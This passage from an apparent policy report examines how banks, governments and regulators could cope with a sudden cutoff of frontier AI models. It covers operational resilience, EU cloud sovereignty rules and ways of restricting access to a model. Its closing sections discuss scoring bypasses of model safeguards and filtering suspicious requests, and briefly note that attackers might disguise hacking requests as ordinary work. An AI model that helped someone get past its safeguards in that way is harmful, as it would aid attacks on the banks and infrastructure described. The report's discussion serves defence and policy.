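Their central result concerns diversification, the reduction in risk that comes from spreading it over many separate cases. A standard formula shows why a shared model limits it. If $n$ agents each have losses with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of their average loss is

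$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{L}) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Variance measures how widely losses vary. If the agents' losses are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), the average loss across 100 agents has 1% of the variance of one agent's loss. If $\rho$ is 0.2 because the agents share a model, the figure is 20.8% for 100 agents and still 20% for a million. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar limit for the average loss in the worst cases.

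They also study problems that spread from agent to agent. Separating groups of agents can contain these problems, but it does not help if a fault in the shared model reaches every group directly. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one model before a problem occurs. Individual firms will do too little because each ignores the harm its choice could do to others.

Their strongest claim, that monitoring cannot prevent irreversible harm, follows largely from assuming that no review can stop an irreversible action. That assumption may fit an agent that has already sent an irreversible payment, but it does not fit a bank that has lost its model and can still find another.

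Leytes warns against reading any of the figures as a forecast for a real institution, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative. The two papers show how harm could spread if their assumptions hold, but they do not estimate how likely that harm is.

### One bank and three lengths of disruption

The invented bank's disputes team receives 1,000 cases a day. With the newest model from Alder, the invented American developer from earlier sections, its 80 employees settle all of them. Without any model, they settle 650. We assume that after a disruption, overtime lets the team settle 50 more cases a day than it receives.

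| | One-day outage | 18-day loss of Alder's newest model | Permanent loss of all US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | None ready in time | Alder's previous model, after two working days | Elm's Chinese open-weight model, after 60 working days |
| Largest backlog | 350 cases | 900 cases | 7,000 cases |
| Defence against hackers | A one-day delay | A slightly weaker model | A weaker model for as long as Elm trails |
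| Likely market reaction | None | Small | Possibly severe |

After the one-day outage, the team clears its 350 late cases in seven working days. Other banks have similar backlogs, but few of their customers wait long enough to run short of money. The security team has a serious problem only if an attack is already under way.

The 18-day loss contains 12 working days if it begins on a Friday evening, as the June suspension did. The team has no model for the first two, which adds 700 cases to the backlog. It then settles 980 cases a day with Alder's previous model, and the backlog grows by another 200 over the other ten days. Overtime clears the 900 cases in 18 working days. If the bank had no fallback, 4,200 cases would be waiting when the model returned, so having a second model ready matters more here than the length of the cutoff.

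After the permanent loss, the bank needs 60 working days to approve and connect Elm's model. Suppose it hires 35 experienced people after 20 days, each able to settle ten cases a day by hand. The backlog then stops growing at 7,000 cases. Once Elm's model is running, each employee settles 11 cases a day, compared with 12.5 on Alder's. The team of 115 settles 1,265 a day and clears the backlog in about 27 working days. After that, the bank needs 91 people for the work that 80 did before.

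The bank's investments could lose value during the same months, because a permanent ban on foreign use would cost American developers a large part of their expected revenue. Suppose the bank holds €500 million of AI companies' bonds that pay 5% interest and mature in seven years. If investors began to demand 8.5% on such bonds, matching the 3.5-point increase in the Bank of England's scenario, the bonds would lose about 18% of their value, or roughly €90 million.

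Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the other banks that would be affected. Every other European bank would be competing for the same experienced staff and for computing to run the same few models. If hiring took 40 working days instead of 20, the backlog would reach 14,000. Attackers would know that many banks were short of staff and relying on weaker defences. A bank that had just lost money on its bonds would also have less capital to absorb a successful attack.

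## Dependence on foreign models in national digital infrastructure

If the United States permanently withdrew its models, hospitals, power companies and armed forces in other countries would face the same shortages as the hypothetical bank. Those countries' governments would also have to deal with the US government, which could attach conditions to restoring access.

### When a model becomes infrastructure

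A model is part of a country's infrastructure if public services, defence, health care or essential utilities cannot run properly without it. Whether they can depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters to patients can have staff write them again. But if a hospital relies on a model to sort emergency scans overnight and no longer employs enough doctors to do it, losing the model could endanger patients within hours.

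A test proposed in the European Parliament makes a similar distinction. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the two members leading work on a new cloud law want operators in highly critical sectors to assess whether each activity that relies on cloud services is critical to essential services, public security or public order. The hospital could therefore find that its scans are critical but its letters are not.

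Politicians used the idea much more loosely in June 2026. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI as essential as electricity, and that British MP Al Carns said hospitals had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Some hospital staff may have been using the model, but it had been on sale for only three days.

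Armed forces may be closer to real dependence. The Pentagon needed months to move its work away from Anthropic, though slow procurement may explain part of the delay.

### How control of a network becomes power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can use other countries' reliance on a network against them. Many international networks grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

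One of the main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its exports.

The theory has three conditions:

- the network has hubs that users cannot easily avoid
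- the state has legal authority over those hubs
- the state's own laws and institutions let it use that authority

The leading developers are American, so frontier models clearly meet the second condition.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate sales of AI models to businesses, but they are easier to avoid than SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it. A hospital can switch models without persuading anyone else to follow, because a model's usefulness to the hospital doesn't depend on how many others use it. American developers are hard to avoid mainly because their models are a few months ahead, a lead that matters most in defence against hackers.

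The third condition is also only partly met. The June order worked, but no court has ruled on it. It also shut out American users, so keeping it in place would be very expensive. If developers start checking nationality when customers sign up, a second order against foreigners would cost the United States less.

Hosted models could produce a strong panopticon effect because officials and companies send them whole documents and questions. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) lists surveillance and foreign legal claims on data among the dangers of relying on foreign clouds. Surveillance through hosted models is a risk but has not been documented.

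Coercion also requires a demand. The June order showed that Washington could cut off its allies, but it demanded nothing from any foreign government. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a more deliberate system, in which allies receive delayed, limited or closely monitored versions of the best models. It argues that this would give Washington leverage only while American models stay well ahead and allies trust the terms. Unpredictable restrictions would weaken both by encouraging allies to build or buy alternatives.

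### What governments said in June

Two days after the order, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to develop and control the technologies it relies on.

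The Grenada Chronicle reports that President Macron of France called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". The order treated Washington's mutual-defence allies the same as its adversaries. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI capability was now the central question for national security and defence.

The G7 summit a few days later produced little beyond general remarks about collaboration and regulation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that European leaders met Trump, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI companies there but did not discuss the order with them.

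Other countries were already tied to Washington through Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Japan and the UK were members, and India had joined in February. The EU and several European governments signed up in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Europe still needed the chips despite the American cutoff. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

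In India, a commentary in Mint argued that the contest had moved from chips to AI itself. The commentary and Bhadelia's remark are outside opinions, not commitments by the Indian or Canadian government.

### Access for allies since then

Allies had complained about access before the order. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including the UK, could initially evaluate the first Mythos model. When the Commerce Department partly lifted the controls on 26 June, access to Mythos 5 returned first to more than 100 American companies and institutions (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, The Business Times, 2026).

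Anthropic then resumed its plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. On 1 July the European Commission was still negotiating for access, though it could already use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model.

The UK's dispute over testing shows that an ally can regain access through lobbying. By 12 October, the White House had dropped its request that developers withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, after lobbying by Narayan, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. The institute should again receive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. This access is for safety testing and does not entitle British hospitals or power companies to use the models.

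Some American politicians want firmer promises of AI access. In November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan called for priority access for Australia and other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the UK, Canada and New Zealand (Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*), but no law yet guarantees it.

### The EU's technological sovereignty package

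On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed the EU's most detailed plan, a package covering chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. The Commission says the EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. European companies have about 15% of the EU cloud market, while three American companies have over 70%.

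The widely reported €422 billion figure is the sum of four estimates in the Commission's plan. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils legislative package on tech sovereignty* gives some of the dates and details.

| Purpose | Estimated investment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, mostly with private money | €200 billion | By 2036 |
| Chips, including about €30 billion for an advanced factory | €120 billion | By 2035 |
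| Cloud and AI projects and public AI computing centres | €100 billion | Not stated |
| Open-source software | €2 billion | Seven years |

The total is the Commission's estimate of what Europe needs rather than committed funding. It also excludes an estimated energy investment gap of €400 billion a year, although data centres need a lot of power. Agence Europe's *No new investments announced by European Commission to fund digitalisation* found no additional funds in the energy part of the package.

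The Commission hopes to draw public money from a new European Competitiveness Fund in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. It is also considering a public investment vehicle that would buy shares in large technology projects alongside private investors. In June it had not decided who would pay into the vehicle, whether the vehicle could borrow, or whether to propose a law to create it. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen* that taxpayers could not pay the bill alone.

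Private money may be hard to find, because European funds raise only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for funds in the United States and 40% for those in China. The European Investment Fund has announced an alliance to raise €80 billion for growing technology companies (*Europe launches investment alliance to mobilise €80 billion for tech scale-ups*), but that money is not set aside for frontier models.

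The EU has begun one part of the plan, opening a call on 30 July for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running models. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) says the call should mobilise €20 billion from the EU, member states and private investors. The EU still hopes to mobilise this money, which is less than 5% of the €422 billion.

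### What the cloud rules would change

The legal centre of the package is the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). It would require governments to assess how much foreign control they can accept for each use of the cloud, then choose one of four assurance levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the requirements:

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
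|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, and protection against foreign data access, sanctions and trade controls | Possibly, with enough legal and technical separation |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting set conditions |
| 4 | EU ownership, and effective control of all software components | No |

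One condition for recognition at level 3 is that the provider's home country cannot force it to degrade or disrupt its service. The US government would have difficulty showing this after the June order, even though the Commerce Department sent the order to a model developer rather than a cloud company.

None of the levels would have kept Fable 5 running. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt could satisfy level 1 and still lose the model. A European-owned cloud could not offer the model without Anthropic's permission, and perhaps an American export licence. A public body restricted to such clouds would avoid a cutoff only by never using the model. CADA also encourages public bodies to use several suppliers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), but that helps only if the suppliers offer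 different models.

The stricter levels would cover little of the market. Nolan reports that about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard, leaving the other 90% open to all suppliers. The strictest level, which includes defence, covers roughly 1% of public procurement, according to a Financial Times estimate cited in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that publicly owned utilities are outside the procurement rules, although the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, named energy grids among her reasons for the package.

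For other contracts, public buyers would have to give some credit for what a bidder adds to Europe's technology industry. The proposal suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this European value, with the other 105 for price and quality. An American bidder with 95 points for price and quality and 2 for European value would therefore beat a European bidder with 80 and 15, by 97 points to 95.

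The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. Many foreign companies think it goes too far, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. A broad duty to buy European could also leave public services with worse or more expensive tools, which would be a definite drawback to weigh against a cutoff that might never happen.

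As of December 2026, CADA is still a proposal. On 11 November, the Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report that would extend the assessments to private operators in critical sectors and replace differing national interpretations with common rules. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that the draft is not the Parliament's final position. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, EU digital laws of this kind usually take one to three years to pass, so CADA could pass as late as mid-2029.

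### What each response leaves dependent

Governments have five main ways to reduce their exposure, and each leaves them relying on someone else.

| Response | What it protects | What still depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Build a national model | Access to that model and its future versions | Chips, and often foreign software or weights |
| Host an open-weight model | Access to the saved copy | The next version, usually from China or the United States |
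| Build domestic computing power | The ability to run any model the country holds | Chips, and the models themselves |
| Pool resources with other countries | A larger budget and more customers | The partners' willingness to share in a crisis |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Use of the best foreign models | The other government keeping its word |

A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans in June for what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model, according to RUSI. Many other programmes have a narrower purpose. Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and ALLaM in the Middle East serve particular languages and regions, which doesn't require matching the best American models.

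Staying at the frontier costs far more than training one model. The EU's €422 billion (about $490 billion) is only slightly more than Anthropic alone has committed to spend on cloud computing, and the EU money also has to cover chip factories and ordinary data centres.

**Domestic computing power.** Each EU gigafactory should match at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. If every chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can sustain in training, one gigafactory could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days:

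$$\frac{10^{26}}{75{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

That is more than any Chinese model had used by late October, so Europe could have enough machines for a very large training run. But its developers would also need computing to run experiments and serve customers, and researchers who know how to use it.

The chips would still come mostly from abroad. Europe depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, and the Commission expects its planned factory to begin pilot production only in 2030–2033. But a chip embargo would cause harm much more slowly than a model cutoff. If a country normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year, it would still have about 80% of its computing power a year after deliveries stopped.

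Foreign companies can also supply local computing. Head Topics reports that Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for data centres that train its models. The data centres would be under Australian law, which might give the Australian government some leverage, but Anthropic would still control the models' weights.

Hosting an existing open-weight model is much cheaper than building a new one. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios for *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese open models would be an attractive and relatively low-risk back-up for some uses. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

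A government that saves a Chinese model's weights can keep using that model, but China's draft export controls could stop it from getting the next version. It would also have to check a foreign model for hidden faults before using it in defence or health care. Europe has a developer of its own, France's Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models. Mistral's models trailed the American ones in June, so a government choosing Mistral then would have accepted weaker performance in return for a supplier subject to EU law.

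Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The EU and its member states already jointly finance a network of supercomputers and 19 centres called AI factories. A wider group would have to agree where to put the machines and whose work comes first when there are too few. Without a binding rule, a host country could favour its own hospitals in an emergency, and its partners would then depend on the host instead of the US government.

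Chicago Policy Review suggests that the United States and its allies negotiate an agreement on access to frontier models. It would settle what determines an ally's level of access, when Washington can restrict it, and what protects the ally from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology to others. This is probably the cheapest way for allies to keep access to the best models, but a government may break its promises if it believes it faces an emergency.

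RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services. A lawsuit might eventually restore access, but a customer such as a hospital could wait weeks for a ruling.

### Whether independence is worth the money

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match American models. She argues that closing a gap of only a few percentage points may not be worth the cost. She would rather Europe built smaller, more efficient models and formed alliances. The simple calculation below uses invented figures to show when she would be right.

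| Preparation | Yearly cost | Loss if foreign access ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €20 billion |
| Hosted open-weight fallback | €0.1 billion | €4 billion |
| National model near the frontier | €2 billion | €1 billion |

If the chance of losing access is 5% a year, the expected yearly cost, including losses, is €1 billion with no preparation, €0.3 billion with the fallback and €2.05 billion with the national model. The national model costs €1.9 billion a year more than the fallback and saves another €3 billion if access ends, so it would be the better choice only if the chance of losing access were above 63% a year.

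A national model could have other benefits, such as skilled jobs, exports and secret military uses that a government would not entrust to a foreign supplier. A fallback could also be much less useful in cyber defence than in office work. These are reasons to spend more on particular abilities, but they don't show that every country needs its own version of Fable.

Mutual dependence may also make a long cutoff unlikely. American developers need foreign customers to help pay for training, and chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC. A government that cut off its allies for years would risk retaliation and lost sales for its companies.

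This restraint works poorly against a sudden order. If the Netherlands stopped selling ASML's machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had, at least until they needed repairs, but access to a hosted model can end in an evening. Mutual dependence did not prevent the June order, perhaps because officials were thinking about hackers rather than Europe's possible response. That dependence may also weaken over time. Chicago Policy Review observes that the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the more pressure it feels to make the same product at home.

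## Rules and preparations that could limit the harm of a cutoff

A firm can prepare for a sudden cutoff order much faster than its government can build a national model or negotiate guaranteed access. Banks in the UK and the EU already have a legal duty to prepare, because the rules on operational resilience (the ability to keep important services running through a disruption) apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

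### What banks must already do

Shelby sets out the British requirements, which have applied in full since 2025. A bank must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption the service could bear. It must also list the people and technology that support each service and show that it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. In the EU, DORA has imposed similar duties since January 2025.

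Suppose the invented bank decides that no customer should wait more than five working days for a disputed payment. Without a model, its team settles 650 of the 1,000 cases that arrive each day. After nine working days, 3,150 cases are waiting and a new one waits just under five days. The bank breaches its tolerance on the tenth day unless it has another model or more staff by then.

Shelby sorts AI systems by what happens if the firm loses them. A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form within its tolerance, and irreducible if nothing could take over. The disputes team's model is degradable in a one-week cutoff but irreducible in a one-month cutoff, unless a second model is ready. A bank would therefore have to classify each system for several lengths of disruption. The classes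 are qualitative, and Shelby suggests also measuring the time and effort that replacement takes.

Shelby also finds two gaps in how the rules work for AI. Firms usually define their tolerances as a length of time without service, but a model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. A cutoff could cause this if a bank's software switched automatically to a weaker fallback. Every system would appear to be working, and the bank might not notice the extra mistakes for weeks. He proposes that firms also set a limit on errors and regularly test the model on cases with known answers.

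The other gap is the "fictional" fallback, which exists only in the firm's plans. A bank might replace its rules-based system for spotting suspicious payments with a model, switch the old system off, and still list it as the back-up. Human staff are a real fallback only if there are enough of them and they still practise the work. A department that bought a model to save money is likely to resist maintaining a real fallback, because it would have to keep paying for some of what the model replaced.

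### The price of a tested fallback

The easiest preparation is the inventory, described earlier, of essential functions and the models they rely on. Compiling it is mostly clerical work, but it only shows the bank where it needs a fallback.

The bank could keep a second supplier's model ready as a fallback by sending it 50 of the 1,000 daily disputes. That would keep the supplier's contract and data approvals current and reveal problems before an emergency. In the 18-day cutoff from the earlier example, a fallback that was ready at once would reduce the largest backlog from 900 cases to 240. However, if staff were 2% slower with the second model, the bank would lose the equivalent of one case a day. It would also have to maintain two sets of instructions and retest both whenever it changed its procedures.

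Shelby recommends connecting software to models through a common interface, so that the firm can change supplier without rewriting each program. This works best if the firm avoids features that only one developer offers, which may mean giving up some of the features that made it prefer a particular model.

A working connection to a second supplier is not enough if that supplier has no spare computing power. The bank could pay to reserve some, but the supplier might promise the same machines to several banks, assuming they would never all need them at once. In a cutoff, they would all need them at once. No bank can see the other banks' reservations, so regulators would have to check whether the supplier has enough machines to keep all its promises.

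### What a contract can promise

A contract can protect a customer fairly well against a developer's own decisions. It can require months of notice before the developer retires a model, and forbid unannounced version changes. It can't give the same protection against a government order. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice in June, so it could not have given its customers 30 days.

For that case, the bank could ask the developer to notify it of a cutoff immediately, keep the previous model available, waive any minimum spend and return the bank's data. These terms would shorten the search for a replacement and reduce the bank's costs, but would not restore access. Developers have reason to resist the financial terms, because a single cutoff order could force them to refund thousands of customers just as sales stopped.

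Changing contracts is not very expensive for a large supplier. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the UK regulators' response to comments on their rules for critical third parties, reports an estimate of about £1 million in legal fees for updating contracts before renewal. The regulators replied that suppliers could avoid most of this cost by waiting for renewal. A small firm that buys access on standard terms has little power to negotiate, so it may depend on regulators to set minimum terms for everyone.

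### Whether to designate model developers

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026), the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. When ministers would not commit to this, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia" and of powers "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

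The Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) confirmed that an AI supplier could be designated if its failure threatened financial stability. She also said the Bank judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though the risk could grow rapidly.

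The Treasury has since designated large cloud companies, but no company as a model developer. Hillier welcomed the first designations in July and said only that there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, which is milder than her committee's January demand. HSF Kramer quotes the Treasury as saying that it intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. Designation usually takes about six months, so the Treasury will miss the committee's deadline for AI developers unless it has already begun the process in private.

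Designation would give a developer several duties that matter in a cutoff, described in a joint supervisory statement by the Bank of England (2024) and the two other regulators.

| Duty | What the developer would have to do | Possible benefit in a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption limit | Set the longest tolerable interruption of each systemic service and share it with customers | Banks can compare it with their own tolerances |
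| Self-assessment | Report on its own compliance within three months, then every year | Regulators learn of weak plans in advance |
| Scenario tests | Show that it could keep the service running in severe but plausible conditions | It could rehearse moving customers to an older model |
| Incident plan and reports | Have a response plan within 12 months, and report incidents to regulators and affected customers | Banks hear what has stopped and what still works |
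| Termination plan | Prepare for an orderly end to the service and the return of customers' data | Banks can build their own exit plans around it |

The termination rule comes closest to covering the events of June. Under the FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*, it applies to termination "for any reason", and the supervisory statement's examples include political causes and sanctions. A developer must give its customers reasonable support while they move, but it need not hand over more technology than an orderly transfer requires, so it could keep its model weights.

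UK regulators can also order a designated supplier to do or not do something, but this power would not stop a US order to cut off access. If they told an American developer to keep serving British banks, it would have to disobey one of the two governments, and Washington has far more power over its staff, chips and money. EU supervisors would have the same problem.

The regulators estimate the whole regime's net benefit at £5 million to £62 million a year, and consider their estimate of the benefits conservative. A major failure at the British bank TSB in 2018 cost an estimated £387.5 million, more than six times the top of that annual range. But much of the expected benefit comes from preventing or shortening technical failures, and a cutoff caused by a foreign legal order is not a technical failure.

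Suppliers and their customers disagreed about the rules when the regulators consulted them. Suppliers wanted to rely on their existing tests and certificates to save money, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability. Of the 62 respondents, 12 warned that designation could entrench the largest suppliers because customers would see it as a mark of quality. Five worried instead that the extra costs would put designated suppliers at a disadvantage, and seven asked whether suppliers might withhold services from banks to avoid designation.

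The Bank of England and its fellow regulators thought both effects unlikely. They forbid suppliers to advertise designation as an endorsement, and they expect compliance costs to offset part of any advantage it brings. They made this judgement before the first designations, which are too recent to show whether it was right. The risk of entrenchment seems greater for models than for most technology, because a few developers already dominate the market and a cautious bank may prefer a supplier that its own regulator oversees. If smaller developers then left the financial market, banks would have fewer fallback suppliers.

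The main argument for designating a developer now is that it would need months to prepare its plans, and the October survey found that financial firms' use of outside AI in important systems was already rising. However, designation requires evidence of a threat to the financial system, and no authority has published evidence that losing a particular developer would cause one. Regulators could wait and collect that evidence first by requiring the largest banks to report which models their essential services use.

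### The "too big to fail" objection

Official status could also make investors expect the government to rescue a developer. They would then lend to it at lower interest rates, as they did to large banks before 2008, while smaller competitors might still pay full rates. The developer could take bigger financial risks, and taxpayers might have to cover its losses. A government might hesitate to restrict a dangerous model if it had declared the developer essential.

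Government backing for AI companies became a public dispute in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. Later that day, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop, and Altman wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

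His argument is stronger for a bankruptcy than for many other kinds of failure, because competitors could rent the failed developer's chips and serve its customers. But a government might still face pressure to rescue the developer to protect its lenders and cloud suppliers.

Regulators can oversee a supplier without committing the government to rescue it. The UK rules give designated suppliers no public money and no access to central-bank loans, and the FCA limits its oversight to the resilience of the services. The rules also require suppliers to plan for their own insolvency, which should make a rescue less likely to be needed. A government could pay to keep a service running without saving its owners. When the British contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018, the government funded its hospital and school services while the shareholders lost their investment. An administrator could likewise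 keep an existing model running for a few months without paying to train the next one.

Refusing to designate any company would not remove the expectation of a rescue either. The US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008 although no regulator had labelled it systemically important. Investors judge what a government would do in a crisis more by how much others depend on a company than by its legal label. The worry about restrictions is weaker when one government designates a model and another restricts it, since a British designation would give the US government little reason to spare an American model.

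### How a government could restrict access with less damage

The government that restricts a model can reduce the harm more than anyone else, but each way of doing so has a security cost.

| Measure | Harm it would reduce | Main security objection |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Firms could avoid building on models likely to be withdrawn | Developers and attackers could learn how to pass the tests |
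| Notice or a wind-down period | Customers would have fewer days without any model | Attackers could use the model in the meantime |
| Limits on specific capabilities | Most ordinary work could continue | The limits rely on safeguards that may have just failed |
| Exemptions for essential services | Hospitals, utilities and banks could keep working | Attackers could steal an exempt organisation's account |

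With two working days' notice, the hypothetical bank could have prepared a fallback before the cutoff, which would have helped it as much as keeping one ready. Notice therefore helps unprepared firms most, and governments can reduce the need for it by requiring important firms to keep fallbacks ready.

A hostile user could use a notice period to look for software flaws or collect answers to train another model. Attackers would also learn from the announcement that a bypass exists. If notice saved customers $100 million and an attack would do $20 billion of damage, notice would be worth giving only if it raised the chance of the attack by less than half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate such a small change reliably, so officials who would take the blame for an attack will usually prefer an immediate cutoff.

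A wind-down could be safer if the developer immediately closed the model to new customers and let only established organisations keep using it for a few days. The objection to a wind-down is still decisive if attackers already know how to remove the safeguards. It is much weaker if the government is worried about an older model whose abilities are widely available elsewhere, or wants to restrict access for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

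**Specific capabilities.** A narrower restriction can block some uses of a model and leave the others available. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, sends suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 and leaves the rest with Fable 5. The filter was not available on 12 June, and Anthropic and its partners spent about two weeks reviewing the problem and building it. A cruder filter that sent every programming request to Opus 4.8 might have been possible sooner. The bank's programmers would then have lost Fable 5, but its disputes team would have kept it. An attacker might still have disguised a hacking request as ordinary office work, so this would have been a reasonable first step only if officials thought the bypass was narrow.

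**Exemptions.** On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, two weeks after they lost access. An exemption list drawn up in advance could have prevented the interruption. Developers could apply such a list by organisation, without checking each employee's nationality. A hospital that reaches the model through another company's software would be harder to protect, because the account belongs to the vendor.

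Allies may not be able to rely on exemptions. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the British government lobbied for one in June and that a source quoted by The Telegraph saw "zero chance" of success. American officials thought they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone, which they did on 30 June. An exemption for a short list of foreign hospitals and payment systems might be easier to negotiate than one for a whole country, because it would give far fewer users access to the model.

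### Rules for judging a bypass

Anthropic wants rules for frontier models "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all developers. It also wants a lasting, transparent process for government involvement in releases, so that defenders know whether they can count on a model. Customers would benefit from that certainty. Anthropic would also benefit, because equal rules would bind its competitors and a large company can afford the testing more easily than a small one.

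Anthropic's draft severity scale could form part of such a process. It scores a bypass on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, and Anthropic proposes to base its own response on the score. In the most severe cases, such as a bypass that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

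The June draft did not explain how to combine the four scores, and the method used could change the result. In the following invented example, each criterion gets up to 5 points.

| Criterion | Bypass A | Bypass B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 5 |
| Breadth | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 5 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |

Bypass A has the higher total score because it is easy to use and widely known, even though it gives attackers almost no new capability. Bypass B could make a competent attacker very dangerous, but few people know how to use it. A government that ranked bypasses by total score would act on the wrong one first. It could avoid this by requiring a high score for capability gain before it considered withdrawing a model.

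Someone also has to do the scoring quickly. Developers benefit from low scores, though a competitor that reports a bypass may want a high one. An independent testing body could compare what the bypass makes possible with what other models already do, but officials might have to act before the tests were finished. A temporary order that expired after a few days unless the tests supported it would limit the harm from a mistake.

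A severity score also leaves out the harm of withdrawing the model. If the bypass of Fable 5 had been discovered after a year of heavy use instead of within days of release, attackers would have posed no greater danger, but the withdrawal would have disrupted many more customers. Officials would then have had a stronger reason to choose a filter or a short wind-down over an immediate cutoff.
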